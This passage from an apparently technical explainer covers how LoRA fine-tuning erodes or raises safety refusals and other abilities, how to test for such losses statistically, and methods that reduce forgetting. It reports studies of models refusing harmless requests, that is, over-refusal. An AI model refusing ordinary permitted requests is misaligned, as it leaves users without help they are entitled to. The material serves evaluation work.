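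Qi and colleagues compared the grades from their judge, GPT-4, with human grades on 400 answers and found moderate agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa rose to 0.79 when they reduced the grades to harmful or not harmful. But their harmfulness rate counts only answers graded 5, so it depends on how well GPT-4 distinguishes a 5 from a 4, and the 0.79 doesn't directly apply to it.

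### Opposite results in 2026

Refusals can also become more common after harmless training. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that one epoch of ordinary LoRA training on 5,000 Alpaca examples raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's refusals of harmful requests from 82% to 95%. The test used 100 requests, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though it could be specific to that training run.

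*Skin-Deep* (2026) reports almost the opposite result. Before fine-tuning, its seven models complied with between 0% and 84% of harmful requests. After LoRA training on 200 harmless examples, six complied with every harmful request, and the seventh, Gemma-2-9B, complied with 68% on average.

| Study | Harmless data for LoRA | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Liu and colleagues | 5,000 Alpaca examples, one epoch | Refusals rose from 82% to 95% in Llama-3.2-3B and fell from 100% to 99% in Qwen3-4B |
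| Wang and colleagues | 5,000 Alpaca or Dolly examples, ten epochs | Safety scores fell in three models on both datasets |
| *Skin-Deep* | 200 examples | Compliance rose in all seven models, to 100% in six |
| Roh and colleagues | Random samples of spoken questions | Harmful answers increased in 15 of 18 comparisons and decreased in three |

The models' starting points explain part of the disagreement. Llama-3.2-3B initially refused only 82% of the requests and had room to improve, while Qwen3-4B already refused all of them and could only get worse. Similarly, in the GSM8K runs of Vishnubhotla and colleagues, the four base models' harmfulness rates ranged from 5.1% to 27.0% before training but were all between 6.9% and 11.2% afterwards. Fine-tuning on the same data may make models behave more alike, which would look like a loss in a very safe model and an improvement in a less safe one. That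 can't explain the results in *Skin-Deep*, where models that had complied with almost no requests ended up complying with all of them.

Refusals in the training data might also matter. Qi and colleagues removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca's roughly 52,000, so a random sample of 5,000 from the original dataset would include about 180 of them. If Li, Liu and colleagues used such a sample, their training data included some refusals. But Wang and colleagues also used 5,000 Alpaca examples and saw safety decline, which counts against this explanation.

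Wang and colleagues trained for ten epochs, but longer training would be an odd cause of the decline, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw safety recover with more epochs. The learning rate could reconcile these results. Multiplying the effective step size αη/r by the number of steps gives a crude measure of how much a model has been trained. It is about 0.06 for one of Wang and colleagues' ten-epoch runs and 0.16 for a single epoch on Alpaca in the Canadian study. Wang and colleagues' run may have ended during the early decline that the Canadian study's model passed through in its first epochs.

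However, the amount of training can't be the whole explanation either, because it doesn't account for the results with their larger datasets. With 50,000 Alpaca examples, the same measure comes to about 0.6, or roughly four of the Canadian epochs, yet Qwen3-8B's safety score fell to −0.3, further than with any smaller dataset. Perhaps new examples keep eroding safety, while repeated ones soon stop teaching the model anything.

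The tests also differ. Li, Liu and colleagues counted refusals, Wang and colleagues mainly used a rating of overall safety, and Roh and colleagues used a classifier for harmful content. Even within one study, refusal rates depend on the prompts. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-3B refused 82% of the harmful requests in one of Li, Liu and colleagues' tests, 74% in another, and at most 2% in a third, whose requests were worded to get around safeguards. A drop in refusals would hardly be visible in the third test.

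To separate these causes, someone could train one model on the same 5,000 Alpaca examples with and without the safety-related ones, save checkpoints from one to ten epochs, and score each checkpoint for refusal and harmfulness on the same prompts. The refusals in the data and the model's starting point seem the most likely reasons for the rise that Li, Liu and colleagues found, but no one has tested either directly.

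### Refusing harmless requests

A rise in refusals isn't necessarily an improvement. A model that goes from refusing 82% of harmful requests to 95% may have become better at recognising harm, or it may have become more reluctant to answer anything that sounds risky, including harmless questions such as how to kill a stuck process on a computer. XSTest includes 250 harmless prompts worded to resemble unsafe ones, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only its 200 unsafe prompts, so their results don't show whether the 4B Qwen model's large fall in harmfulness came with more refusals of harmless requests.

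*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. It includes a control adapter to separate the side effects of LoRA from those of safety training. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the control raised refusals by 8 to 10 percentage points on two sets of harmless prompts that looked like attempts to get round safeguards. The base model had refused 20% to 22% of those. On plain harmless prompts, where the base model had refused 4.5%, refusals rose by only 0.2 points, so a developer who tested only plain requests would have missed the change.

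Training on refusals had a much larger effect. Adapters trained to resist attempts to bypass safeguards refused 74% to 84% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, and 32% to 36% of plain harmless prompts. So if refusals in Alpaca did cause the rise from 82% to 95%, they could also have made the model refuse more requests from ordinary users.

Even a small rise in over-refusal can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a company's support model receives 10,000 messages a day, of which ten are harmful. Raising refusals of harmful requests from 82% to 95% would prevent about one harmful answer a day. If refusals of harmless requests also rose by one percentage point, about 100 more customers a day would get no help. Whether that is a good trade depends on how dangerous the prevented answer would have been, so a company that offers help with medicines may decide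 differently from one that sells printers.

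## How to detect the loss before release

Text prediction, instruction following and refusal can each get worse while the score on tickets improves, so a developer has to test each one separately and run the same tests on the base model. Most of the effort goes into making the two sets of scores comparable and telling a real loss from chance variation.

### The retention check, step by step

The developer starts by listing what users may ask the model to do, which is usually more than it was fine-tuned for. In the ticket example, customers might want a summary, a translation or an explanation of a bill, and a few will ask for something harmful. Past customer messages are a good source for this list.

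Abilities that a model gained late in its original training may deserve the most attention. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, fine-tuned four instruction-following models on invented news articles or biomedical documents. Instruction training had raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores by 23.5 points on IFEval and 22.4 in mathematics, and full fine-tuning on the news articles lowered them by 14.9 and 25.4. On BIG-Bench Hard, the earlier gain was only 4.2 points and the loss was 1.4. The correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss ranged from 0.56 to 0.98 across the four models. Fine-tuning with a rank-16 LoRA adapter did less damage. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's scores by 4.8 points on IFEval and 6.3 in mathematics, and slightly improved Qwen3-8B's scores on both.

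Each ability needs its own score, because an average can hide a loss. Kaplan (*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, 2026) deliberately made models worse by fine-tuning them on bad advice. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven traits didn't change, although the model had clearly changed on two of them.

The developer then scores the base model with the same prompts, chat template, decoding settings and length limit that the fine-tuned model will get. With QLoRA, the fair baseline is the compressed base model without the adapter, because compression alone can lower scores.

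The base model is worth scoring twice, to see how much a score varies without any fine-tuning. When Ashkboos and colleagues ran the base Qwen3-8B three times on the 198 questions of GPQA, it scored 48.0%, 56.6% and 53.5%, a difference of 17 questions between the first two runs. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and should give nearly the same answers each time, so the evaluation may have shuffled the answer options between runs. On the much larger MMLU-Pro, the three scores were within 0.1 points of each other.

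If users or operators can change a setting, the developer should test both models with it on and off. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers hardly changed even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A company that tested the model only with reasoning on, then switched reasoning off to save money, would have released it without testing the setting in which it got worse.

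The developer decides how large a loss to accept on each test before scoring any fine-tuned model, because someone who sees the scores first can easily find a reason to accept a loss of six points instead of five. Padmanabhan and colleagues allowed a fall of about five points on each of IFEval, mathematics and programming, then chose the checkpoint with the best target score among those within the limit. But one checkpoint they list as passing had lost 9.6 points on IFEval.

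The developer now scores every candidate checkpoint and saves each answer so that it can be compared with the base model's answer to the same question. The questions used to choose a checkpoint shouldn't also supply the final scores. Suppose 20 checkpoints have each truly lost 2 points, and chance typically moves each measured score up or down by 2 points. If those errors are independent, the best of the 20 will appear, on average, to have gained 1.7 points. Real checkpoints answer the same questions, so their errors are partly shared and the bias is smaller. The developer can avoid this bias by keeping a second set of questions unused until the choice is final.

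### When a drop is larger than chance

A score on n questions is an estimate of the model's accuracy on all questions of that kind. If the true accuracy is p, the typical chance error, called the standard error, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model gets 80% of 500 questions right, the standard error of its score is 1.8 points. The difference between two such scores has a larger standard error, about 2.5 points, because both scores contain chance errors. A difference of less than about twice its standard error, or 5 points in this case, could easily be due to chance.

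This calculation treats the two models as if they had answered different questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing them on each question instead. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, drop out of the comparison. Let b be the number that only the base model gets right and c the number that only the fine-tuned model gets right. Then

fall in score = (b − c)/n

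SE of the fall = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

Suppose the base model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly and the fine-tuned model answers 385. The score has fallen by 3 percentage points, but the strength of the evidence for a real loss depends on how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

| Comparison | Lost (b) | Gained (c) | Standard error | Fall divided by standard error |
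|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, few flips | 25 | 10 | 1.2 points | 2.6 |
| Paired, many flips | 70 | 55 | 2.2 points | 1.3 |
| Averages only | Unknown | Unknown | 2.6 points | 1.2 |

McNemar's test makes the same comparison without an approximation. If fine-tuning had no overall effect, each flip would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would then occur about 1.7% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 70 to 55 about 21% of the time.

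Generating several answers to each question and averaging their scores reduces the error further. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated that the smallest significant difference between two typical models on HumanEval's 164 problems is 11 points when comparing averages, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and repeated answers. Repetition helps so much because variation between a model's answers to the same question usually adds more error to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does.

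A model's average score can stay the same even when many of its answers change between right and wrong. If it loses 60 correct answers and gains 60 on other questions, customers who relied on the first 60 get worse answers. On Kalajdzievski's multiple-choice test, the fine-tuned model lost only 2.1 points but changed 32.8% of its answers, so up to 17% of the questions could have gone from right to wrong and up to 15% from wrong to right.

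Some answers flip between the base model and the fine-tuned model only because of guessing. If two models guess on the same 100 four-option questions, about 19 answers will go from right to wrong and 19 from wrong to right. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) counts the two directions separately and subtracts the flips expected from guessing. A developer can get a similar correction by counting how many answers flip between two runs of the base model. The questions that went from right to wrong are then worth reading, since they may have something in common.

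Rewording a question adds less information than writing a new one. Kaplan wrote 30 questions for each of two traits and reworded each question six ways, making 180 prompts per trait. If a model always answered all six versions alike, the 180 prompts would give no more information than 30, and treating them as independent would make the standard error about 2.4 times too small. Kaplan therefore uses the original question as the unit of analysis.

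Running many tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a model that has lost nothing has a 40% chance of failing at least one. *evalci* (2026), a Python library that handles pairing, repeated answers and multiple comparisons, includes a reanalysis of a public leaderboard. A third of the gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. A developer who sees one alarm among ten tests can repeat that test with new questions.

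### Three small losses in FORM-8B

*LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* calls the losses of FORM-8B, its QLoRA version of Qwen3-8B, "minimal degradation". It reports intervals and McNemar tests for the model's coding results but not for the retention scores. The standard errors below treat the two models' scores as independent.

| Test | Questions | Before | After | Change | Standard error | 95% interval |
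|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 9,183 | 76.5% | 73.9% | −2.6 | 0.6 | −3.8 to −1.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 200 | 92.0% | 90.5% | −1.5 | 2.8 | −7.0 to +4.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 63.4% | 62.8% | −0.6 | 5.3 | −11.0 to +9.8 |

The falls of three problems on GSM8K and one on HumanEval are well within chance. Pairing the answers couldn't change that. Even if only three GSM8K answers changed, all from right to wrong, chance would produce a result that one-sided 25% of the time, as often as three coin tosses all land the same way. But these results don't show that the abilities survived, because FORM-8B could have lost several points in mathematics or programming without these tests detecting it.

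The fall on MMLU is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. FORM-8B got about 240 more questions wrong than the base model. Given the two scores, the fall would be at least 3.5 standard errors whichever answers flipped. The paper calls its 9,183 questions the full test set. MMLU has 14,042, but the missing questions would hardly affect this calculation.

The paper's conclusion that QLoRA "effectively prevents catastrophic forgetting" is too broad, because the clearest of its three results is a loss and none of the tests measures instruction following or refusal. "Minimal" may still be a fair description of the size of that loss. The untuned model couldn't write a single valid FORM program on the main benchmark, while FORM-8B matched the expected output on 97.7% of the tasks. A physicist might gladly give up 2.6 points of general knowledge for that improvement.

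### Cheaper signals and what they miss

Running every retention test on twenty checkpoints takes time, so a developer may first rule some out with a faster measure, most commonly perplexity on general text. Curth and colleagues used perplexity to find severe damage in their small Pythia models, but it may barely change when a model loses a rare kind of fact.

Perplexity can be a poor substitute for testing the ability itself. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures perplexity on text from IFEval and from MT-Bench, a test of conversation. On IFEval, OLMo2-13B had a perplexity of 14.54 with LoRA on the middle layers, versus 14.70 with LoRA on all layers. The paper describes this as a substantial improvement, but the difference is about 1% and doesn't show whether either model follows the instructions.

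A test made of true and false sentences takes almost as little compute. *Beyond Perplexity* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) gives a model some context and two continuations of similar length and style, only one of which is true. The model passes if it gives the true one a higher probability, so it doesn't have to generate any text. The paper takes its facts from the fine-tuning text to measure learning, but a developer could take them from unrelated text to measure retention. Keeping only the pairs that the base model gets right would be a mistake, because the score could then only fall, and any random change would look like a loss. A model can also pass this test without being able to produce the fact when asked.

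KL divergence from the base measures how far the fine-tuned model's predictions have moved. At one position in a text it is

KL = Σ p₀(y) ln(p₀(y)/p(y)),

where p₀(y) and p(y) are the probabilities that the base model and the fine-tuned model give to the next token y. It is zero if they agree completely. On general prompts, this detects changes even where the base model's answers were poor or where gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Kalajdzievski chose a closely related measure for those reasons. But it doesn't distinguish harm from improvement, and an average over tokens can give the wrong order of importance.

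Averaging KL divergence over a whole reply can hide a large change at the first token. Suppose that after fine-tuning, a model's chance of opening with a refusal when it gets a harmful request falls from 95% to 66%, and nothing else in its 200-token reply changes. The KL divergence is 0.25 at the first token but only 0.0013 per token on average. Suppose a different adapter moves 5% of the probability at every token to symbols the model will almost never write. Its average KL divergence is 0.051, about 40 times as large, although the model's most probable replies could be unchanged. Reporting the first few tokens separately, and harmful prompts separately from the rest, would make the drop in refusals much easier to see.

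### Can KL divergence on target inputs predict forgetting?

A developer can also measure KL divergence on the tickets themselves, which requires no general data. Shenfeld and colleagues tested how well this measurement predicts forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning, with dozens of combinations of settings such as learning rate and batch size. They then measured forgetting on six unrelated tests, including IFEval, MMLU and HumanEval. A quadratic function of KL divergence on the new task alone explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

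The fit between KL divergence and forgetting was much closer in an experiment small enough to repeat hundreds of times. A three-layer network first learned to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, where any digit of the right parity counted as correct. It was then trained further on the digits alone. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, compared with 34–58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. Supervised training on labels constructed to solve the digit task with the smallest possible KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that KL divergence is more than a by-product of forgetting, at least in this network.

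*Retaining by Doing* found a correlation of only 0.52. The study trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, MMLU or the arithmetic game Countdown, and estimated KL divergence from 100 examples of each task. It compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on either a larger model's answers or the trained model's own correct answers. The paper lists the results for the two smallest models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

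The low correlation comes partly from pooling the three tasks. KL divergence reached 1,255 on Countdown but never exceeded 49 on MMLU. A Qwen model with a KL divergence of 3.0 on MMLU lost 14 points on other tasks, while a Llama model with 70.6 on Countdown lost nothing, so no single threshold could work for both. Within each task, the correlations calculated from the listed results are 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the other two, though each is based on only six models.

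Even those correlations mostly reflect the gap between reinforcement learning, which had low KL divergence and little forgetting, and supervised training, which had more of both. In four of the six comparisons between the two kinds of supervised data, the model with the larger KL divergence forgot less. The study therefore gives developers little reason to rely on KL divergence when choosing between supervised checkpoints.

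Neither study is very informative about LoRA. Shenfeld and colleagues report that all their weight updates had full rank, so they weren't using LoRA, and *Retaining by Doing* doesn't mention adapters. Padmanabhan and colleagues included LoRA when they tested the idea in 2026 on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the correlation between forgetting and KL divergence on the training domain.

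| Model | Training text | IFEval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each figure compares six training methods. With six points, a correlation has to be above 0.81 or below −0.81 to be significant, so these results don't establish whether the relation holds. Only one of the six methods was LoRA. A better test would be to train several dozen adapters at different ranks and learning rates and measure both quantities on each.

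It may seem odd that tickets could reveal anything about losses elsewhere, given that target validation can't. The difference is that target validation measures success, while KL divergence measures distance from the base model. Suppose a ticket has two equally good replies, X and Y:

| Model | X | Y | Wrong reply | Success | KL from the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80% | 0 |
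| Adapter 1 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.14 |
| Adapter 2 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 95% | 1.47 |

Both adapters have the same success rate, but the second reversed the base model's preference between the good replies. It changed the model more than the task required, and some of the extra change may carry over to other text.

Whether KL divergence from the base model on target inputs reflects changes on other inputs is an empirical question. In the earlier example with two weights, three models gave identical outputs on every ticket, so their KL divergence from the base on tickets would also be identical. Yet their general losses rose by 0.095, 0.525 and 2. KL divergence on target inputs can be a useful warning sign, but it can't replace a test on other inputs.

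### A minimal test set for the ticket adapter

The company with the ticket model could choose a checkpoint using a few hundred prompts for each ability, then run a larger set of tests once on that checkpoint. The table gives the smallest loss that each final test would detect 80% of the time at a 5% significance level. That loss is about 2.8 standard errors, or 2.8√(f/n), where n is the number of questions and f is the share of them on which exactly one of the two models succeeds.

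| Final test | Prompts | Detectable loss if 10% flip | Detectable loss if 20% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541 | 3.8 points | 5.4 points |
| The company's own list of other requests | 300 | 5.1 points | 7.2 points |
| Random MMLU questions | 2,000 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Harmful requests from SORRY-Bench | 440 | 4.2 points | 6.0 points |
| Harmless XSTest prompts that look harmful | 250 | 5.6 points | 7.9 points |

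The 10% and 20% shares are assumptions, which the company can replace with figures from the checkpoints it has already scored. If the base model refuses nearly every harmful request, far fewer answers will flip and the test will detect smaller losses. For example, losing six refusals across the 440 prompts (1.4%) and gaining none would be statistically significant. For the two safety tests, the company should also read a sample of the answers, in case the judge has misclassified some because their style is new.

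The whole set has 3,531 prompts, so scoring the base model twice and the chosen checkpoint once would take about 10,600 replies. Measuring perplexity on a few hundred ordinary documents would take little extra compute and would reveal a general collapse.

Suppose the company accepts a loss of up to five points on each test and releases the adapter only if the whole 95% interval for the change in score lies within that limit. On IFEval, the adapter fails 30 prompts that the base model passed and passes 18 that the base model failed. The score falls by 2.2 points, with an interval from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 0.3, so the adapter meets the limit on this test.

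On the company's own 300 requests, the adapter loses 14 and gains 5, a fall of 3.0 points. The interval runs from a loss of 5.8 to a loss of 0.2, so the adapter doesn't pass. The company reads the 14 lost requests and finds that 9 of them asked for an answer in Spanish. Because it noticed this pattern only after looking, it would next write 200 new requests in Spanish and score both models on those.

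## Ways to reduce the loss and what they cost

If the new test confirms that the ticket adapter has damaged the model's ability to answer in Spanish, the company could retrain with a lower learning rate or for fewer epochs, though this sometimes gives up much of the improvement on the target task. Other remedies change the training data, the loss function or the form of the update, and two work on a finished adapter without retraining.

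### Mixing in general data

The developer can add general text to the tickets, which researchers call replay. If a share p of the training examples is general text, the optimiser minimises

(1 − p) × target loss + p × general loss.

In the example with two weights, training on the target alone ended at (0.5, 0.5) and raised the general loss by 0.525. With p = 1%, the combined loss is lowest near (0.951, 0.048), where the target loss is less than a millionth and the general loss has risen by 0.095. Every point on the line a + b = 1 fits the tickets equally well, so even a tiny weight on the general loss determines where along the line the combined loss is lowest.

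It works slowly, however. With a step size of 0.1, the target loss is almost zero after 20 steps, but the rise in general loss is still 0.49 and takes about 1,000 steps to fall to 0.10. A developer who stopped as soon as the loss on the tickets stopped improving would get hardly any benefit.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured the effect in 1,500 runs. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned all the weights on 12 kinds of text, mixing in between 0% and 5% of the pretraining data. From each run they kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss on the target. The results fit the formula

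rise in pretraining loss ≈ C·D^β / ((1 + Mp)N)^γ + E,

where D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters, and the other letters except p are constants fitted to each kind of text. In this formula, adding pretraining data has the same effect as enlarging the model. For scientific papers M is 544, so a 1% share counts as much as making the model 6.4 times larger. With 30 million tokens of such papers, the formula predicts these rises:

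| Model size | No pretraining data | 1% pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million parameters | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 1.27 billion parameters | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% is enough to prevent forgetting, a slightly stronger claim than their formula supports. At 1%, the first term shrinks to about 4% of its original size for mathematics problems but only to 49% for Wikipedia. The constant E, about 0.06 for scientific papers, doesn't shrink.

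Mixing in pretraining data barely changed the lowest validation loss on the target domain, although training took more steps to reach it. When target data was scarce, a small share of pretraining data lowered that loss by limiting overfitting, but too large a share raised it.

All of these runs used full fine-tuning, and the paper leaves PEFT to future work. The combined loss has the same form whichever weights the optimiser trains, so the basic mechanism should carry over to LoRA. The constants may not, because a low-rank adapter has fewer ways to fit both kinds of data. Developers also rarely have the pretraining data, and web text contains few examples of refusing a harmful request or obeying a word limit, so developers would have to add such examples separately.

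The base model can generate general text to replace the missing data before fine-tuning starts. The average loss on this text is a constant plus the fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the base model. This loss is lowest when the model hasn't changed, so training on the text only keeps it close to the base model. Training on text from other sources also shifts the model towards the style of that text.

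In *Capacity-Gated Forgetting in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Narula, Sharma and colleagues tested replay while training Qwen3.5-9B-Base on medical exam questions. Their measure of forgetting, based on the 57 subjects of MMLU, was 0.352 without replay. It fell to 0.142 with 100 real replay examples and to 0.070 with 100 that the model had generated. Accuracy on the medical questions was 78.0% without replay, 77.5% with real examples and 78.5% with generated ones.

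The reduction in forgetting is large for so little data, but the result covers only one model and one target dataset, and Narula and colleagues list four checks they have yet to run. The medical scores are all multiples of half a point, as they would be on a test of 200 questions. If that was the test size, the differences amount to one or two answers. The result suggests that replay does little harm to medical accuracy here, but it doesn't show that generated examples improve it.

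### Penalising changes that matter elsewhere

Instead of training on general data, a developer can use it once to find out which weights the old abilities depend on, and then penalise changes to those weights. LaLoRA, the method in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation*, derives its penalty from the approximation used earlier for a small change Δ,

rise in general loss ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ.

Only the entries of A and B can change, so let φᵢ be the value of entry i and φᵢ⁰ its value before training. H describes the curvature for every pair of entries. For a rank-16 adapter on a 4096 by 4096 matrix, that would be 131,072 squared, or about 17 billion numbers. LaLoRA keeps only the diagonal, which has one number per entry, and estimates each one by Fᵢ, the squared gradient of the log-probability on general examples, summed over a few batches. Training then minimises

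target loss + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(φᵢ − φᵢ⁰)²,

where the developer chooses λ. An entry with a large Fᵢ is expensive to move, and one with an Fᵢ near zero is almost free.

In the example with two weights, this kind of penalty works much better than one that treats both weights alike. In the table, each penalty has the strength at which the target loss ends at 0.04.

| Penalty | a | b | Target loss | Rise in general loss |
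|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.525 |
| Equal for both weights | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.336 |
| Weighted by curvature | 0.762 | 0.038 | 0.04 | 0.061 |

The equal penalty only makes the update smaller, while the weighted one moves it to the weight that matters less to other text.

With LoRA, the penalty limits changes to B but not to A if the developer computes F before training, as the method prescribes. B is zero at that point and is a factor in the gradient for A, so Fᵢ is zero for every entry of A. Changes to A still affect the output once B is no longer zero. This may not matter much in practice, since Ban and Ji found that training hardly changes the input directions that A responds to.

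The researchers trained rank-16 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics and measured retention by average accuracy on WinoGrande, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. They chose one λ to favour retention and another to favour the target domain, and averaged results over three random seeds.

| Method | Retention tests | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA, set for retention | 64.9% | 24.0% |
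| LaLoRA, set for the target | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| Equal penalty, set for retention | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| Equal penalty, set for the target | 63.3% | 24.8% |

LaLoRA scored four points higher than plain LoRA on the retention tests and 0.8 points lower on mathematics, and the mathematics difference is well within the variation between seeds. The equal penalty retained slightly more at its retention setting but lost 6.4 points on mathematics. The two penalties did about equally well at the milder settings, so using curvature in the penalty seems to matter mainly when the penalty is strong.

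Computing F takes very little data, and one batch from each dataset was nearly as good as two. But those batches came from the same three datasets as the retention tests. Computing F from WinoGrande alone or ARC-Challenge alone still reduced forgetting on all three. However, all three are multiple-choice tests of everyday or scientific reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same penalty would preserve a model's Spanish ability or refusal behavior.

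*LoKI*, by Wang, Ping and colleagues, uses a stricter version of the idea. The method estimates how much each row of certain weight matrices contributes to the model's answers on MMLU, then trains only the rows that contribute least, taking an equal number from each layer. The analysis took about ten seconds per question on one consumer graphics card, and a developer needs to run it only once for each base model. Because the method uses MMLU to choose the rows, a different test would measure what it preserves more fairly.

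### Limiting the direction of the update

Two of the methods compared by Huang and colleagues restrict the update without using any general data. Orthogonal fine-tuning replaces W with WR, where R is a rotation built from a trained matrix Q:

R = (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹, with Qᵀ = −Q.

When Q is zero, R is the identity and the model is unchanged. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so inputs that were easy to tell apart remain so when they reach W. If W = UΣVᵀ, then WR = UΣ(VᵀR), so the rotation also preserves W's singular values and output directions and therefore can't create an intruder dimension.

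R uses fewer parameters by rotating small blocks of the input separately. With 4,096 inputs and blocks of 32, there are 128 blocks with 496 trainable numbers each, for a total of 63,488. This is close to the 65,536 in a rank-8 LoRA adapter.

A large rotation can still do damage by making W respond to one input as it used to respond to a quite different one, even though every singular value is unchanged. Huang and colleagues found that supervised training rotated a few directions much more than the rest, which may explain the remaining losses. With blocks of 32, training on mathematics lowered general performance by 2.60 points on Qwen but 12.30 on Llama.

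KeepLoRA avoids the strongest directions of W on the theory that they hold the model's general abilities. In the earlier rank-one example, an adapter had no effect on an unrelated request if A was at right angles to it. KeepLoRA is designed to have a similar effect without knowing the requests in advance, by assuming that they mostly use the strong directions.

The tickets probably use those directions too, so the restriction can also block useful learning. On Qwen, KeepLoRA lost only 3.22 points on the general tests after training on mathematics, but it also learned less mathematics than plain LoRA. It did poorly on Llama, where the mathematics score fell 12.43 points below the base model's and the general score still fell by 12.29.

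### Shrinking the finished adapter

After training, the developer can replace W + ΔW with W + cΔW, where c is between 0 and 1. For LoRA, this means multiplying α by c, so trying another value only requires rerunning the tests.

Shrinking works when the target loss is nearly flat around the finished model and the general loss isn't. In the example with two weights, c = 0.8 moves the model from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.4). That keeps 96% of the improvement on the target and removes 36% of the rise in general loss. Real adapters can behave the same way. For example, Xie and Alanwar's mathematics adapter for Llama gave a lower perplexity on Wikipedia text at half strength.

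In the two-weight example, gradient descent passes through (0.4, 0.4), so stopping there would give the same model as shrinking. In real training, Huang and colleagues found that shrunken versions of the final model gave better combinations of target and general scores than checkpoints saved during training. They conclude that early stopping can't reach the same trade-off. This fits Joshi and colleagues' finding that severe forgetting begins early. But the learning rate followed a schedule planned for the full run, so it was still high when the early checkpoints were saved. A shorter run with its own complete schedule might do better.

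For an orthogonal adapter, Huang and colleagues shrink the rotation by replacing Q with √c·Q, so that c = 0.4 reduces small angles to about 63% of their size. They also tried giving each layer its own factor, chosen to bring every layer's update down to the strength of the weakest one. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on mathematics:

| Model | Mathematics | General tests |
|---|---|---|
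| Base model | 35.30% | 46.97% |
| Orthogonal adapter, as trained | 46.93% | 44.37% |
| Orthogonal adapter, c = 0.4 | 48.10% | 47.53% |
| LoRA rank 8, as trained | 42.47% | 39.22% |
| LoRA rank 8, layers evened out | 44.93% | 43.11% |

The orthogonal adapter's recovery on the general tests looks real, because the neighbouring settings of c = 0.3 and 0.5 scored 48.64% and 46.93%. The improvement in mathematics is probably due to chance, because the model scored only 45.77% and 46.63% at those settings, and a single problem in the smallest of the three mathematics sets can move the average by 1.1 points. After training on medicine, the same c = 0.4 raised the general score from 42.40% to 48.15% and left the medical score almost unchanged.

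Evening out the layers recovered about half of what LoRA had lost and didn't require choosing c. It also raised LoRA's mathematics score by 2.46 points, though this result also comes from a single run.

Huang and colleagues report that mixing the orthogonal weights directly, as W + cΔW, works worse than shrinking the rotation, but their figures for direct mixing look suspicious. For every c from 0.1 to 0.9, the mathematics score stayed between 43.9% and 44.6% and the general score between 43.6% and 44.5%. At c = 0.1 the model should be close to the base model, which scored 35.30% on mathematics and 46.97% on the general measure, so the scaling may not have worked as intended.

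Their results for LoRA adapters trained by reinforcement learning are also hard to interpret. Scaling the 200-step adapter by 0.7 raised its general score from 44.64% to 47.31%, but in their main results they report 48.27% for what seems to be the same adapter without scaling. The two scores without scaling differ by 3.63 points, more than the 2.67-point gain from scaling.

### Training on the model's own answers

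Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards answers that someone else wrote, even when its own answers were already good. In on-policy training, the model generates its own answers and learns from those that pass a check. Most reinforcement learning for language models works this way.

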